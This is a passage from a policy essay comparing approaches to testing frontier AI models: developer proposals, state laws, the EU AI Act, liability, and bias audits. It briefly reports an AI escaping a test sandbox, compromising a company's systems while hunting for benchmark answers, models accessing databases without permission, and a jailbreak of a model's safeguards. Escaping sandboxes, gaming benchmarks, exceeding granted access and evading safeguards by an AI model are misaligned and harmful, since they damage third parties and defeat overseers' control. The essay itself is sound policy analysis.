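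Anthropic acknowledges that AI testing is a young discipline and that it is more confident about some parts of its plan than others. It would therefore rely on expert judgement rather than a single score, with the evaluator weighing the model's abilities against the developer's safeguards. Hawley and Blumenthal would instead make testing compulsory now and decide on standards once there are results to base them on.

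Their order makes sense for loss of control, where nobody yet knows what a pass would look like. The case for waiting is weaker for cyberattacks, because a tester can at least check whether an attack the model wrote works. Failing such a test would be a good reason to hold back a release, but passing would be less informative, since the testers may not have found the prompts that bring out the ability.

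### Who would gain from an approval rule

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The first suspicion is reasonable, because a large developer can absorb the cost of evaluations more easily than a small one. Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier, and argues that their effect on competition depends on the threshold at which they apply and on who pays for them.

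Anthropic's plan sets a financial threshold, so a start-up would have no obligations under it until it was earning or spending a great deal. This answers much of the objection, but a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's. A higher threshold therefore protects more start-ups but leaves a greater number of dangerous models untested.

Parts of the proposal also go against Anthropic's commercial interest. The company opposes any federal law that overrides state rules on catastrophic risk unless the law is at least as strict as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework. A single lenient law would presumably be cheaper to follow. Within days of the essay, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, so the company knows how government control over releases can hurt its business. These facts don't prove that Anthropic's motives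 are pure, but the case for testing doesn't depend on its motives.

More troublingly, officials could favour one developer over another. A policy memo on the Federation of American Scientists site criticises the current voluntary US scheme because the director of the National Security Agency helps to set its secret benchmarks and also decides which models meet them. An approval agency could end up with the same two roles. Anthropic's option of letting the agency act only on findings by the developer or an outside evaluator would reduce this risk, but the agency could not act if both of them missed something.

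### What a delay would cost

Amodei's essay contains a good argument against modeling AI testing on drug approval. He writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process, and he wants faster reviews because AI will soon produce more candidates than regulators can handle. He distinguishes between AI itself, where he worries more about missing a risk, and its applications, where he worries more about slowing progress. But the two are hard to separate, because delaying a better model that would help researchers find medicines also delays the medicines. IFP, a think tank that supports some preparation for automated AI research, warns against taking any decision to slow AI progress lightly.

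The burden of a required test depends heavily on how long it takes. Suppose a developer replaces its best model every six months. A 30-day test would take up a sixth of that time, a delay that may be tolerable for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A review as long as a drug's would last longer than a dozen generations of models.

Legislators could set a deadline, but they would have to decide what happens if the testers miss it. OpenAI's proposal would require a federal evaluation before release, but the evaluator couldn't block the model, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation was late. As Khan points out, the requirement would be only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up. Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, a staff shortage could delay safe models along with dangerous ones. Either way, an approval regime needs an agency large enough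 to test every frontier release promptly.

### Danger before release

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of an isolated test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were looking for the answers to a benchmark during an internal cyber evaluation, according to Tom's Hardware. A rule requiring models to pass a test before release would not have prevented the unreleased model from doing this, and the accident happened during the kind of test that the rule would require. Such a rule might also increase internal risks if developers responded by keeping their strongest models for their own use.

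The proposals only partly cover developers' internal use of their models. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill in the U.S. Congress defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer, so its ban doesn't cover internal use. Its duty to take part in testing is broader, and the Department of Energy could apparently demand access to a system the developer didn't plan to release. Anthropic's framework would require developers to report on risks from internal use and protect their models from theft. It is less clear whether an agency could order a company to stop using a model internally. The framework's remedies refer to "deployed" models, but it mentions "internal deployments" elsewhere, which suggests that "deployed" includes internal use.

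Two House members responded to the accident with the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a dangerous system. But the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during structured testing, so an identical accident would not appear to trigger the new power, according to Tom's Hardware. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Amodei has since called for independent evaluators to work inside the frontier laboratories. These evaluators could examine a model during training, months before its developer decides whether to release it.

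## The view that developers should design the tests and outsiders should verify them

To approve models before release, a government needs a pass mark, and there is no agreed pass mark for loss of control. Supporters of outside verification would let developers design the tests. The law would require each large developer to publish a safety framework, which explains how it tests its models and what it does about the results. Outsiders would then check that the developer follows its framework.

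### Why leave the design to developers

Singer and colleagues, in a November 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, give two main reasons for this view. Frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and AI changes so quickly that a rule can soon be out of date. They write that in the year after California passed SB 53, some risks went from hypothetical to documented, as models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. A developer that notices a new ability in March can add a test for it in April, while a legislature may need a year and will probably learn about the ability from the developer.

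Suppose a law required every developer to run the same 100 hacking exercises. Once the best models solved all 100, the test could no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a much more dangerous one, but companies would still have to run it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules.

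Law still has a role under this approach. Most large developers had published frameworks before any statute required it, but a company can quietly drop a voluntary promise. If the law requires the company to keep its promise, breaking it can lead to a fine. The disclosures also give legislators evidence for stricter rules later. Singer and colleagues hope this will help legislators avoid having to choose between acting too early and acting too late.

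Singer and colleagues trace the "trust but verify" approach to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after he vetoed SB 1047. The group concluded that disclosure is not enough and that someone independent has to validate an industry's claims, citing tobacco companies, which misled the public despite the evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes this passage to criticize California's own law.

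The Carnegie report makes this case. Since finishing their work on it, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and another writer has joined the California office that receives developers' incident reports. The report discloses these moves, and they don't make its argument wrong. But they suggest that few people have the expertise to verify a frontier developer's claims, and that developers are hiring some of them.

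### What California and New York require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting later fine-tuning. Its main duties apply to developers of these models whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. Each must publish a framework describing its approach to ten topics, including the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities dangerous, the safeguards it applies above them, the security of its models' weights, its use of outside testers, and the risks of using its own models internally.

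The statute sets the topics a developer must address but lets the developer decide what to say about them. For example, a developer has to say how it approaches the use of outside testers, but it could presumably write that it rarely uses them.

When the developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and state how much outside evaluators were involved. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

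SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. It gives officials no right to test a model themselves. The Attorney General can sue a developer that lies or breaks its own framework, but only after learning of the violation. The company's own staff are probably the most promising source of that information, because the law protects employees who work on serious safety risks if they report a violation or a substantial danger. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that without a firm requirement for outside verification, the state may end up enforcing the law only in fairly egregious cases.

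Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the text with a version modeled on California's law. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

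Neither the version of New York's AI safety law that Hochul signed in December nor the text that replaced it, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires any audit, one-time or annual. Legal summaries disagree on this point. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists auditing among the law's obligations, while MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the legislature dropped audits from earlier drafts.

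New York goes further than California in one respect. A developer must describe "in detail" how it handles the ten topics, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider further reporting requirements. A vague framework that satisfies California might therefore fail in New York. But New York left out California's protections for employees who report problems.

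### What Illinois adds

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same ten topics and size and revenue thresholds. It adds a yearly outside audit, which has "no analog" in the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois passed the act despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers, according to Skadden.

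| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| Framework | Describes the developer's approach to ten topics | Describes "in detail" how the developer handles the same topics | Same as California |
| Who tests the model | The developer | The developer | The developer |
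| Who checks compliance | State officials, with no audit | State officials, with no audit | An outside auditor every year, as well as state officials |
| Protection for staff who report problems | Yes | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking. These restrictions protect secrets, but they could make a long record of test results hard to check.

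In a signed report, the auditor then states whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any important deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state gets the redacted copy too, so the Attorney General may have to decide whether to sue without seeing the passages the developer removed.

The act fines a developer for skipping the audit, violating its own framework or making false statements. An adverse audit finding carries no separate penalty, so it matters mainly as evidence that the developer violated its framework or made false statements.

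### Checking compliance and testing the model

An Illinois auditor checks whether the company has followed the law and its own framework, which is different from testing what the model can do.

Suppose a developer's framework requires the model to try to break into 50 simulated company networks before each release. If it gets into more than 10, only vetted customers may use it. The model gets into eight, so the developer releases it to everyone. An auditor would confirm from the logs that there were 50 attempts and eight successes, check that the right manager signed off, and conclude that the developer had complied with its framework.

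An outside tester would run its own tests on the model. Given more time and better hacking tools, the model might get into 19 networks. The developer would still have followed its framework, but its test would have been too weak to show what the model could do. Conversely, a company that skipped its test would fail the audit even if its model could hardly hack anything.

The audit is still useful because it can catch a company that skips a test to meet a launch date or records a result wrongly, and it can show whether the safety staff have real authority. It also relies on skills that accountants and security auditors already have, although the auditor must have worked with people who understand frontier safety. But this kind of audit can't show that a model is safe, and a company shouldn't claim that it does.

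The distinction between the two may be less clear in practice. The Illinois audit covers every duty in the act's section on frameworks, including the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk. The act neither requires nor forbids auditors to rerun part of the test, but an auditor who doubted the eight successes could argue that doing so was reasonably necessary.

### California's approved auditors

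Illinois asks auditors only for "demonstrated competence" and doesn't license them. That competence will be hard to judge because the profession barely exists. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise.

California's SB 813, from September 2026, requires the Government Operations Agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of a model or system. They may charge market rates, but not fees that depend on the result, and they must be free of the assessed company's control. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

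The January 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a California AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the state Senate's floor analysis. The enacted law has no commission, though some online summaries still describe the older version. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, presents the law as a framework for independent safety assessments, but under the enacted text nobody has to hire an assessment organisation or undergo an audit to sell AI in California.

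The incentive to hire an auditor anyway is fairly weak. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under the state's standards is relevant evidence, but it doesn't decide the case. The companion law, AB 1405, creates the state's register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports.

California will therefore have approved auditors that developers don't have to use. Illinois requires an audit but has no approved auditors. A developer could presumably meet the Illinois requirement by hiring an organisation that California has designated. This would add a quality check that the Illinois audit lacks and bring the California organisations some customers.

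### The EU looks behind the framework

The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models also rely heavily on documents that developers write, but they give the regulator more power. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue. The provider must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

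The act doesn't specify how to do this. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the act, and those that don't must convince the Commission in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

Under the code's safety chapter, the developer writes a framework much like California's. It sets its own risk levels and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also writes a report on each model and normally must send it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

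The main difference from the American laws is what the regulator can do if it isn't persuaded. The Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it directly or through appointed experts. It can also require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. Fines go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $300 million, compared with up to $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

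A European developer also can't defend itself just by showing that it followed its framework. The act requires it to assess and reduce the risks, so following a framework that is too weak to do that isn't enough. However, the Commission has had its powers for only a few months, so it's still unknown how often it will question a developer's judgement.

### OpenAI's plan for a federal evaluator

Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, Congress would build on the three state laws and require large developers to undergo an annual compliance audit, which only Illinois requires now. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", because the states develop the rules first and the federal government copies them. The federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

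The blueprint would also strengthen CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests models for the US government by agreement with their developers. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before release. It would test their abilities and safeguards and recommend changes. The developer would publish the findings and its response, but would still decide whether to release the model, even if CAISI thought it was dangerous.

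Outside organisations certified by CAISI would also carry out periodic assessments. These would cover things that a test before release can miss, such as powerful models that a company uses only internally and progress towards AI that improves itself. The plan therefore includes both compliance audits and tests of the models themselves, which is more than any of the three states requires.

A public recommendation from a respected agency like CAISI would put some pressure on a developer, because releasing a model against that advice would look bad to customers and worse in court if the model later caused harm. The blueprint would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation, but a system that did poorly in its evaluation would apparently still qualify.

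Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* includes the objection that the plan leaves unclear what should happen if an evaluation suggests a model is too dangerous to release. Competition between companies makes this problem worse, since the developer most willing to ignore a recommendation would be first to market. Khan's critique for the Institute for Security and Technology adds that most of what the regime needs hasn't been built, and that much of the work would fall to policymakers, not OpenAI. Overriding the state laws before CAISI was ready could temporarily leave the country with less verification.

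OpenAI may be moving towards a stricter position. In a later statement, it called for shared "safety bars" that would determine when development should slow or stop, and for putting those bars ahead of faster progress. If the evaluator can only make recommendations, some other body would probably need the power to enforce the bars.

In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act would bring outside audits of frontier developers into federal law. Illinois will let developers comply with its law by following federal rules instead, as long as those rules include incident reporting and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own.

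If the bill matches the prime minister's description, Australia's planned law will go further than Illinois's because outsiders will evaluate the models themselves. The law will still need to specify what happens when an evaluator finds a serious problem.

### The problem of weak frameworks

A developer can follow a bad framework perfectly. If a company promises to spend 20 hours looking for ways around its safeguards before each release, an Illinois auditor can confirm that it spent 20 hours. Another company might promise 2,000 hours and spend only 1,900. The auditor would have to consider whether that was a material deviation, and the company could face a fine even though it spent 95 times as long on testing as the first company.

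The American laws may even give developers more reason to word their frameworks cautiously than to test cautiously. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, so every specific promise is a legal risk. A lawyer would probably advise the company to write that it tests "as appropriate". Auditing strengthens this incentive, because an auditor can more easily show that a company has broken a precise promise than a vague one.

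Defenders can answer that frameworks are public. Researchers, journalists and customers can compare them, and a company that promises 20 hours when its rivals promise 2,000 will have to explain itself. Comparison works better when the promises are specific, which is a good reason for New York's "in detail" requirement. Illinois also makes developers publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so outsiders can check the claims more easily.

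Under all three state laws, a developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could apparently loosen a threshold, release a model under the looser version, and explain the change a few weeks later. Requiring the explanation before the release would prevent this with almost no extra burden.

Another reply is that a standard written by legislators could be just as weak and would take longer to fix. Anthropic's trouble with the fixed list of requirements in its own policy supports this. The reply is a good argument against writing test procedures into a statute, though it is less convincing against any legal limit on how much risk a developer may accept. Developers know more than anyone about how to test their models, but that doesn't entitle them to decide how much risk other people should live with.

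A law can set such a limit without designing the tests. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version that Hochul first signed, banned the release of a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. The March amendments removed both rules. The first would have prohibited a dangerous release even if the developer had perfectly followed a weak framework, and the second would have let an outsider find out whether a test was too easy.

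Hochul's complaint about specificity is partly justified here, because reasonable people can disagree about which risks are unreasonable. Courts apply similarly vague standards in negligence cases, but usually after someone has been hurt. A regulator that wanted to act earlier would need its own evidence about the model, which a compliance audit wouldn't provide.

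## The view that testing should stay voluntary

People who want testing to stay voluntary would mostly leave judgements about risk to the courts. They would let developers and employers choose their own tests, and have the law punish those whose systems cause harm.

### Compulsory tests that may not work

Opponents of mandates often begin by arguing that AI testing is immature. The California Chamber of Commerce, the technology trade group TechNet and two other business associations called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent" in a letter opposing one of California's auditing bills. They said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

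Making tests of AI systems compulsory may keep bad tests in use, because a vendor that has passed has less reason to pay for a better one. Its customers may also take the pass as proof that the product is safe.

The Chamber also doubted that the seven-member commission in an earlier version of SB 813 could write standards for fields as different as health care and finance. It argued that established standards bodies bring together thousands of experts over many years. Ohio and Connecticut were working on their own schemes, and TechNet worried that a developer selling in several states could face technically incompatible "best practices" with no clear gain in safety.

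Most of these arguments are against passing testing laws now, or against having many different ones, not against ever having them. The associations' letter describes the auditors they would accept, who would be independent, certified, bound by clear standards and legally accountable for misconduct. However, TechNet opposed SB 813 even though the bill didn't require anyone to have an audit. The Chamber, which wanted amendments, asked whether the commission's standards might become "de facto regulatory benchmarks". That is a fair question, since a voluntary standard can become hard to refuse once courts and customers expect it.

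Voluntary testing already happens at the frontier. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI have offered their models to CAISI for testing before release since 2024, and that many other leading labs have joined them. It backs a proposal from the policy writers Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that would have labs share models with materially new abilities a few weeks before release and would need no new law. The institute also warns that any regulatory choke point will eventually become a political tool for whoever holds office.

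However, a lab can decline voluntary testing, and one that is behind its rivals has a strong reason to skip a test that would delay its next model.

### What compliance costs

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000. Verification could add another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to roughly 5% to 9% of the system's value. The Commission's researchers reached these figures by estimating the staff time each task would take and what that time would cost. They estimated that a company without a quality management system would have to spend much more, €193,000 to €330,000, to set one up.

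These estimates are old and predate the final text of the law. The high-risk duties don't start until December 2027, so nobody can yet compare the estimates with companies' actual spending. They are also of little use for estimating the cost of testing frontier models, whose safety evaluations are a different kind of work.

The estimates do show why small firms worry. Suppose setting up the management system costs €200,000. A vendor with 1,000 customers for its CV-ranking tool could recover this by charging each €200, while a vendor with 20 customers would have to charge each €10,000. The smaller vendor might well leave the market, even if its tool were fairer.

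Open-weight developers publish their models' weights for anyone to use. Many earn little or nothing from each copy, so they have little or no sales revenue to cover the cost of a test. They also can't retest or repair copies that other people have changed.

The revenue thresholds in the American frontier AI laws spare small developers these costs. A similar exemption is harder to justify when testing is required because of how a system is used, since an applicant rejected by a faulty tool is no better off if a small company made it.

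### Liability instead of tests

Tort law lets people who have been harmed seek compensation from whoever is responsible. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as America's current default way of governing frontier AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that it should be the main one. He starts from the fact that developers and their customers get most of the benefit of a more capable model, while other people bear most of the risk.

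Suppose that skipping a month of safety tests would earn a developer an extra $50 million but add a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The added expected harm is $100 million. Skipping the tests is profitable if other people bear that harm, but loses the developer $50 million on average if it has to pay for the harm itself. Having to pay gives the developer a reason to find the tests that reduce the risk most for the money, and to replace them when better ones appear, without the law having to specify any test.

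The same reasoning applies to ordinary uses. An employer whose ranking tool unlawfully disadvantages women can face a discrimination claim even if no statute requires a bias audit, so a careful employer would check the tool anyway.

Weil thinks current American law is inadequate because victims have to prove negligence and punitive damages (payments beyond the victim's losses) are tightly limited, according to *Post series on "Liability Law for reducing Existential Risk from AI"*, a summary of Weil's proposals. Weil would make developers strictly liable, so that they pay even if they took reasonable care. They would also have to carry insurance that increases with their models' dangerous abilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, a notice for one of Weil's talks. The insurance requirement is lighter than a testing mandate,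 but it is still a legal duty that applies before any harm.

Insurers could do the testing. An insurer that might have to pay a $1 billion claim has good reason to examine a model before covering it, and can charge more if the developer refuses. Insurers already sell AI-specific liability products, as *Acting with AI* (2026) notes. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurers mostly cover what their customers can be sued for, so their influence depends on the liability rules. It also argues that regimes in which victims don't have to prove fault generally fit well with insurance.

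### Disasters that no company can pay for

A lawsuit comes after the harm, and money can't undo a disaster that kills thousands of people. Defenders of liability can answer that the threat of having to pay works in advance, as in the example above, but it works only if the company could pay.

If the developer in the example is worth $10 billion, it can't lose more than that, however large the disaster. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything costs it $10 million on average, less than the $50 million it earns by skipping the tests, so it would skip them even under strict liability. Weil accepts the basic problem, writing in the abstract of *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes so large that compensation would not be feasible.

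Weil proposes using punitive damages to make developers pay for this risk earlier, in cases where the harm was small enough to compensate. Suppose releasing a model creates $1 billion of expected catastrophic harm and has a one-in-ten chance of causing a minor accident that reveals the same weakness. If a court added $10 billion to the damages for the minor accident, the developer would pay $1 billion on average, which matches the risk it created.

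This is clever, but the court would need a credible estimate of how likely the catastrophe had been. That probably requires the kind of test that opponents of mandates call immature. With a bad estimate, the court could let a reckless company off or bankrupt a careful one. One post in Weil's series covers how technical safety researchers could help with this, which suggests that a liability system would eventually have to solve the measurement problem too.

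Victims may also struggle to prove their case. A rejected applicant may not know that software ranked the CVs, and would need data on other applicants to show a pattern. A hospital hit by a cyberattack would have to find out which model the attackers used and whether it made a difference. Strict liability removes the need to show carelessness, but a victim still has to show that the system caused the harm.

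Insurance or compensation funds could pay victims without settling every question of fault. *Acting with AI* warns that insurance alone can encourage carelessness, because the insured company no longer bears the full loss. It would tie liability to checks on how the system behaves. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that checks before release can't reliably predict harms that emerge in use, and that existing liability rules are also inadequate.

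In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil writes that liability is not an effective tool for supplying public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid. Better test methods are arguably a public good. A good test for loss of control would help all of a developer's competitors, so the developer would probably invest too little in inventing one.

Some opponents of mandates also object to liability. According to Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, Frazier has argued that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt smaller developers, and that it is too early to rely on existing tort law for AI. But if testing duties and lawsuits are both premature, little besides its reputation is left to restrain a careless company.

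Other legal scholars see liability as a stopgap until regulation arrives. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung took this position in the article that Weil was answering. Their view seems better for catastrophic risks, because the incentive liability creates is weakest where the harm is largest. Liability could play a much larger role for smaller and more frequent harms, provided that victims can get the evidence.

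### Colorado repeals its assessments

In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad AI statute. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and complete impact assessments. Governor Jared Polis signed the statute but complained of a "complex compliance regime" and set up a working group to revise it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

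*Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, describes two failed attempts to amend the act in 2025, one in the regular session and one in a special session. It also describes a lawsuit that the AI developer xAI filed in April 2026, arguing that parts of the act violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. The US Department of Justice moved to join the case, and Colorado's attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcement while the court considered xAI's request to block the act.

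Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, after both chambers had passed it by large majorities. It drops the duty of care, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. From January 2027, an employer using the CV-ranking tool must tell applicants that it does so and give rejected applicants an explanation within 30 days. Those applicants can then correct inaccurate personal data and ask for a human review, to the extent that this is commercially reasonable. The definition of "materially influence" gives ranking as an example, so a vendor's argument that its tool "only ranks" would probably fail.

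These rights help someone whose CV the software misread. They are much less useful against discrimination, because an applicant who learns why she was rejected still doesn't know that 20% of men got through and only 14% of women. She also can't sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first.

She could still sue under ordinary discrimination law, where the replacement law may be stronger than it looks. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the new law divides liability for discrimination between developer and deployer (here, the vendor and the employer) according to fault, and voids contracts that try to shift it. The vendor can be liable if the employer used the tool as intended. Goodwin expects that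 both may therefore adopt the testing and internal controls that the legislature has just stopped requiring, to prove that they were careful.

That is the voluntary view in practice, and nobody yet knows whether it will work. Colorado's experience shows how hard it is for one state to keep a broad mandate when its governor, the industry and the federal government all oppose it. It doesn't show that compulsory assessments cost too much or catch too few problems, because the original duties never took effect. New York City's enforcement record is more useful on that question.

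### A voluntary scheme and a forced withdrawal

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which set up something close to what Ball and Frazier had proposed. Officials would design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to models with advanced cyber abilities for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order stated that nothing in the relevant section authorised mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models.

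Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone.

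The two sides disagree about how serious the danger was. Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the method gave access to the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic disputes this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It says the researchers got the model to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the exercise, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the code.

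Voluntary tests did not prevent the dispute. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations helped test the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch. But nobody had agreed how serious a jailbreak (a method of bypassing safeguards) had to be before a model should be withdrawn. This supports the claim that test standards are immature, though it also shows that a government may act without agreed standards.

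The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day. Anthropic had added a filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited its GPT-5.6 release to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become "the long-term default", according to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk consultancy RANE.

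In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concluded that the scheme was "voluntary" in name only. Conner argued that no single step amounted to licensing, but that after the action against Anthropic every developer knew what could happen if it refused a request. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion.

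The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, points out that by October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who could read it. Protect Democracy sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but officials then declined to hand over the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Secrecy also hurts smaller competitors. The large companies have seen the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

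Officials gained control over releases and used it unpredictably, which opponents of mandates can fairly say they warned about. But the government relied on export law, not a testing mandate, so keeping testing voluntary would not have protected Anthropic. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers export law a strained fit, but the order's disclaimer of licensing did not limit powers under other laws.

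A statute could do better if it set a published standard, a deadline and a right to go to court, which is roughly what Conner and Anthropic both want. It would also have to stop officials from using export controls to bypass that process. Otherwise developers could face both a formal test and an informal veto.

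## Whether bias audits find discrimination

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) is one of the few AI testing mandates with years of enforcement to examine. Since July 2023, it has barred employers and employment agencies from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

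The audit compares results between groups, which does not by itself establish discrimination. If a tool selects women at a lower rate than men, that is a reason to investigate, but the tool may be ranking applicants on a qualification that the job requires and that fewer of the women have. American employers can defend such a tool by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Similar selection rates give only limited reassurance, because a tool can treat individual women unfairly even when the rates are equal.

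### What the auditor calculates

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law, and its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out two calculations. The first is for tools that select candidates or sort them into classes. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. The auditor does this for men and women, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity.

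The combinations matter because a tool could have similar selection rates for men and women overall, and for Black and white applicants overall, but still reject most Black women. However, they also divide the applicants into very small groups. In the city's example, with 2,571 applicants, the ratio for women is 0.98 and the lowest for any racial group is 0.84. The ratio for Native American women is 0.79, but there are only 17 of them, and the tool selected seven. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. An auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why and still report its size and selection rate.

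The second calculation is for tools that give scores. The auditor finds the median score of the whole sample and calculates the share of each group that scored above it. The impact ratio compares these shares.

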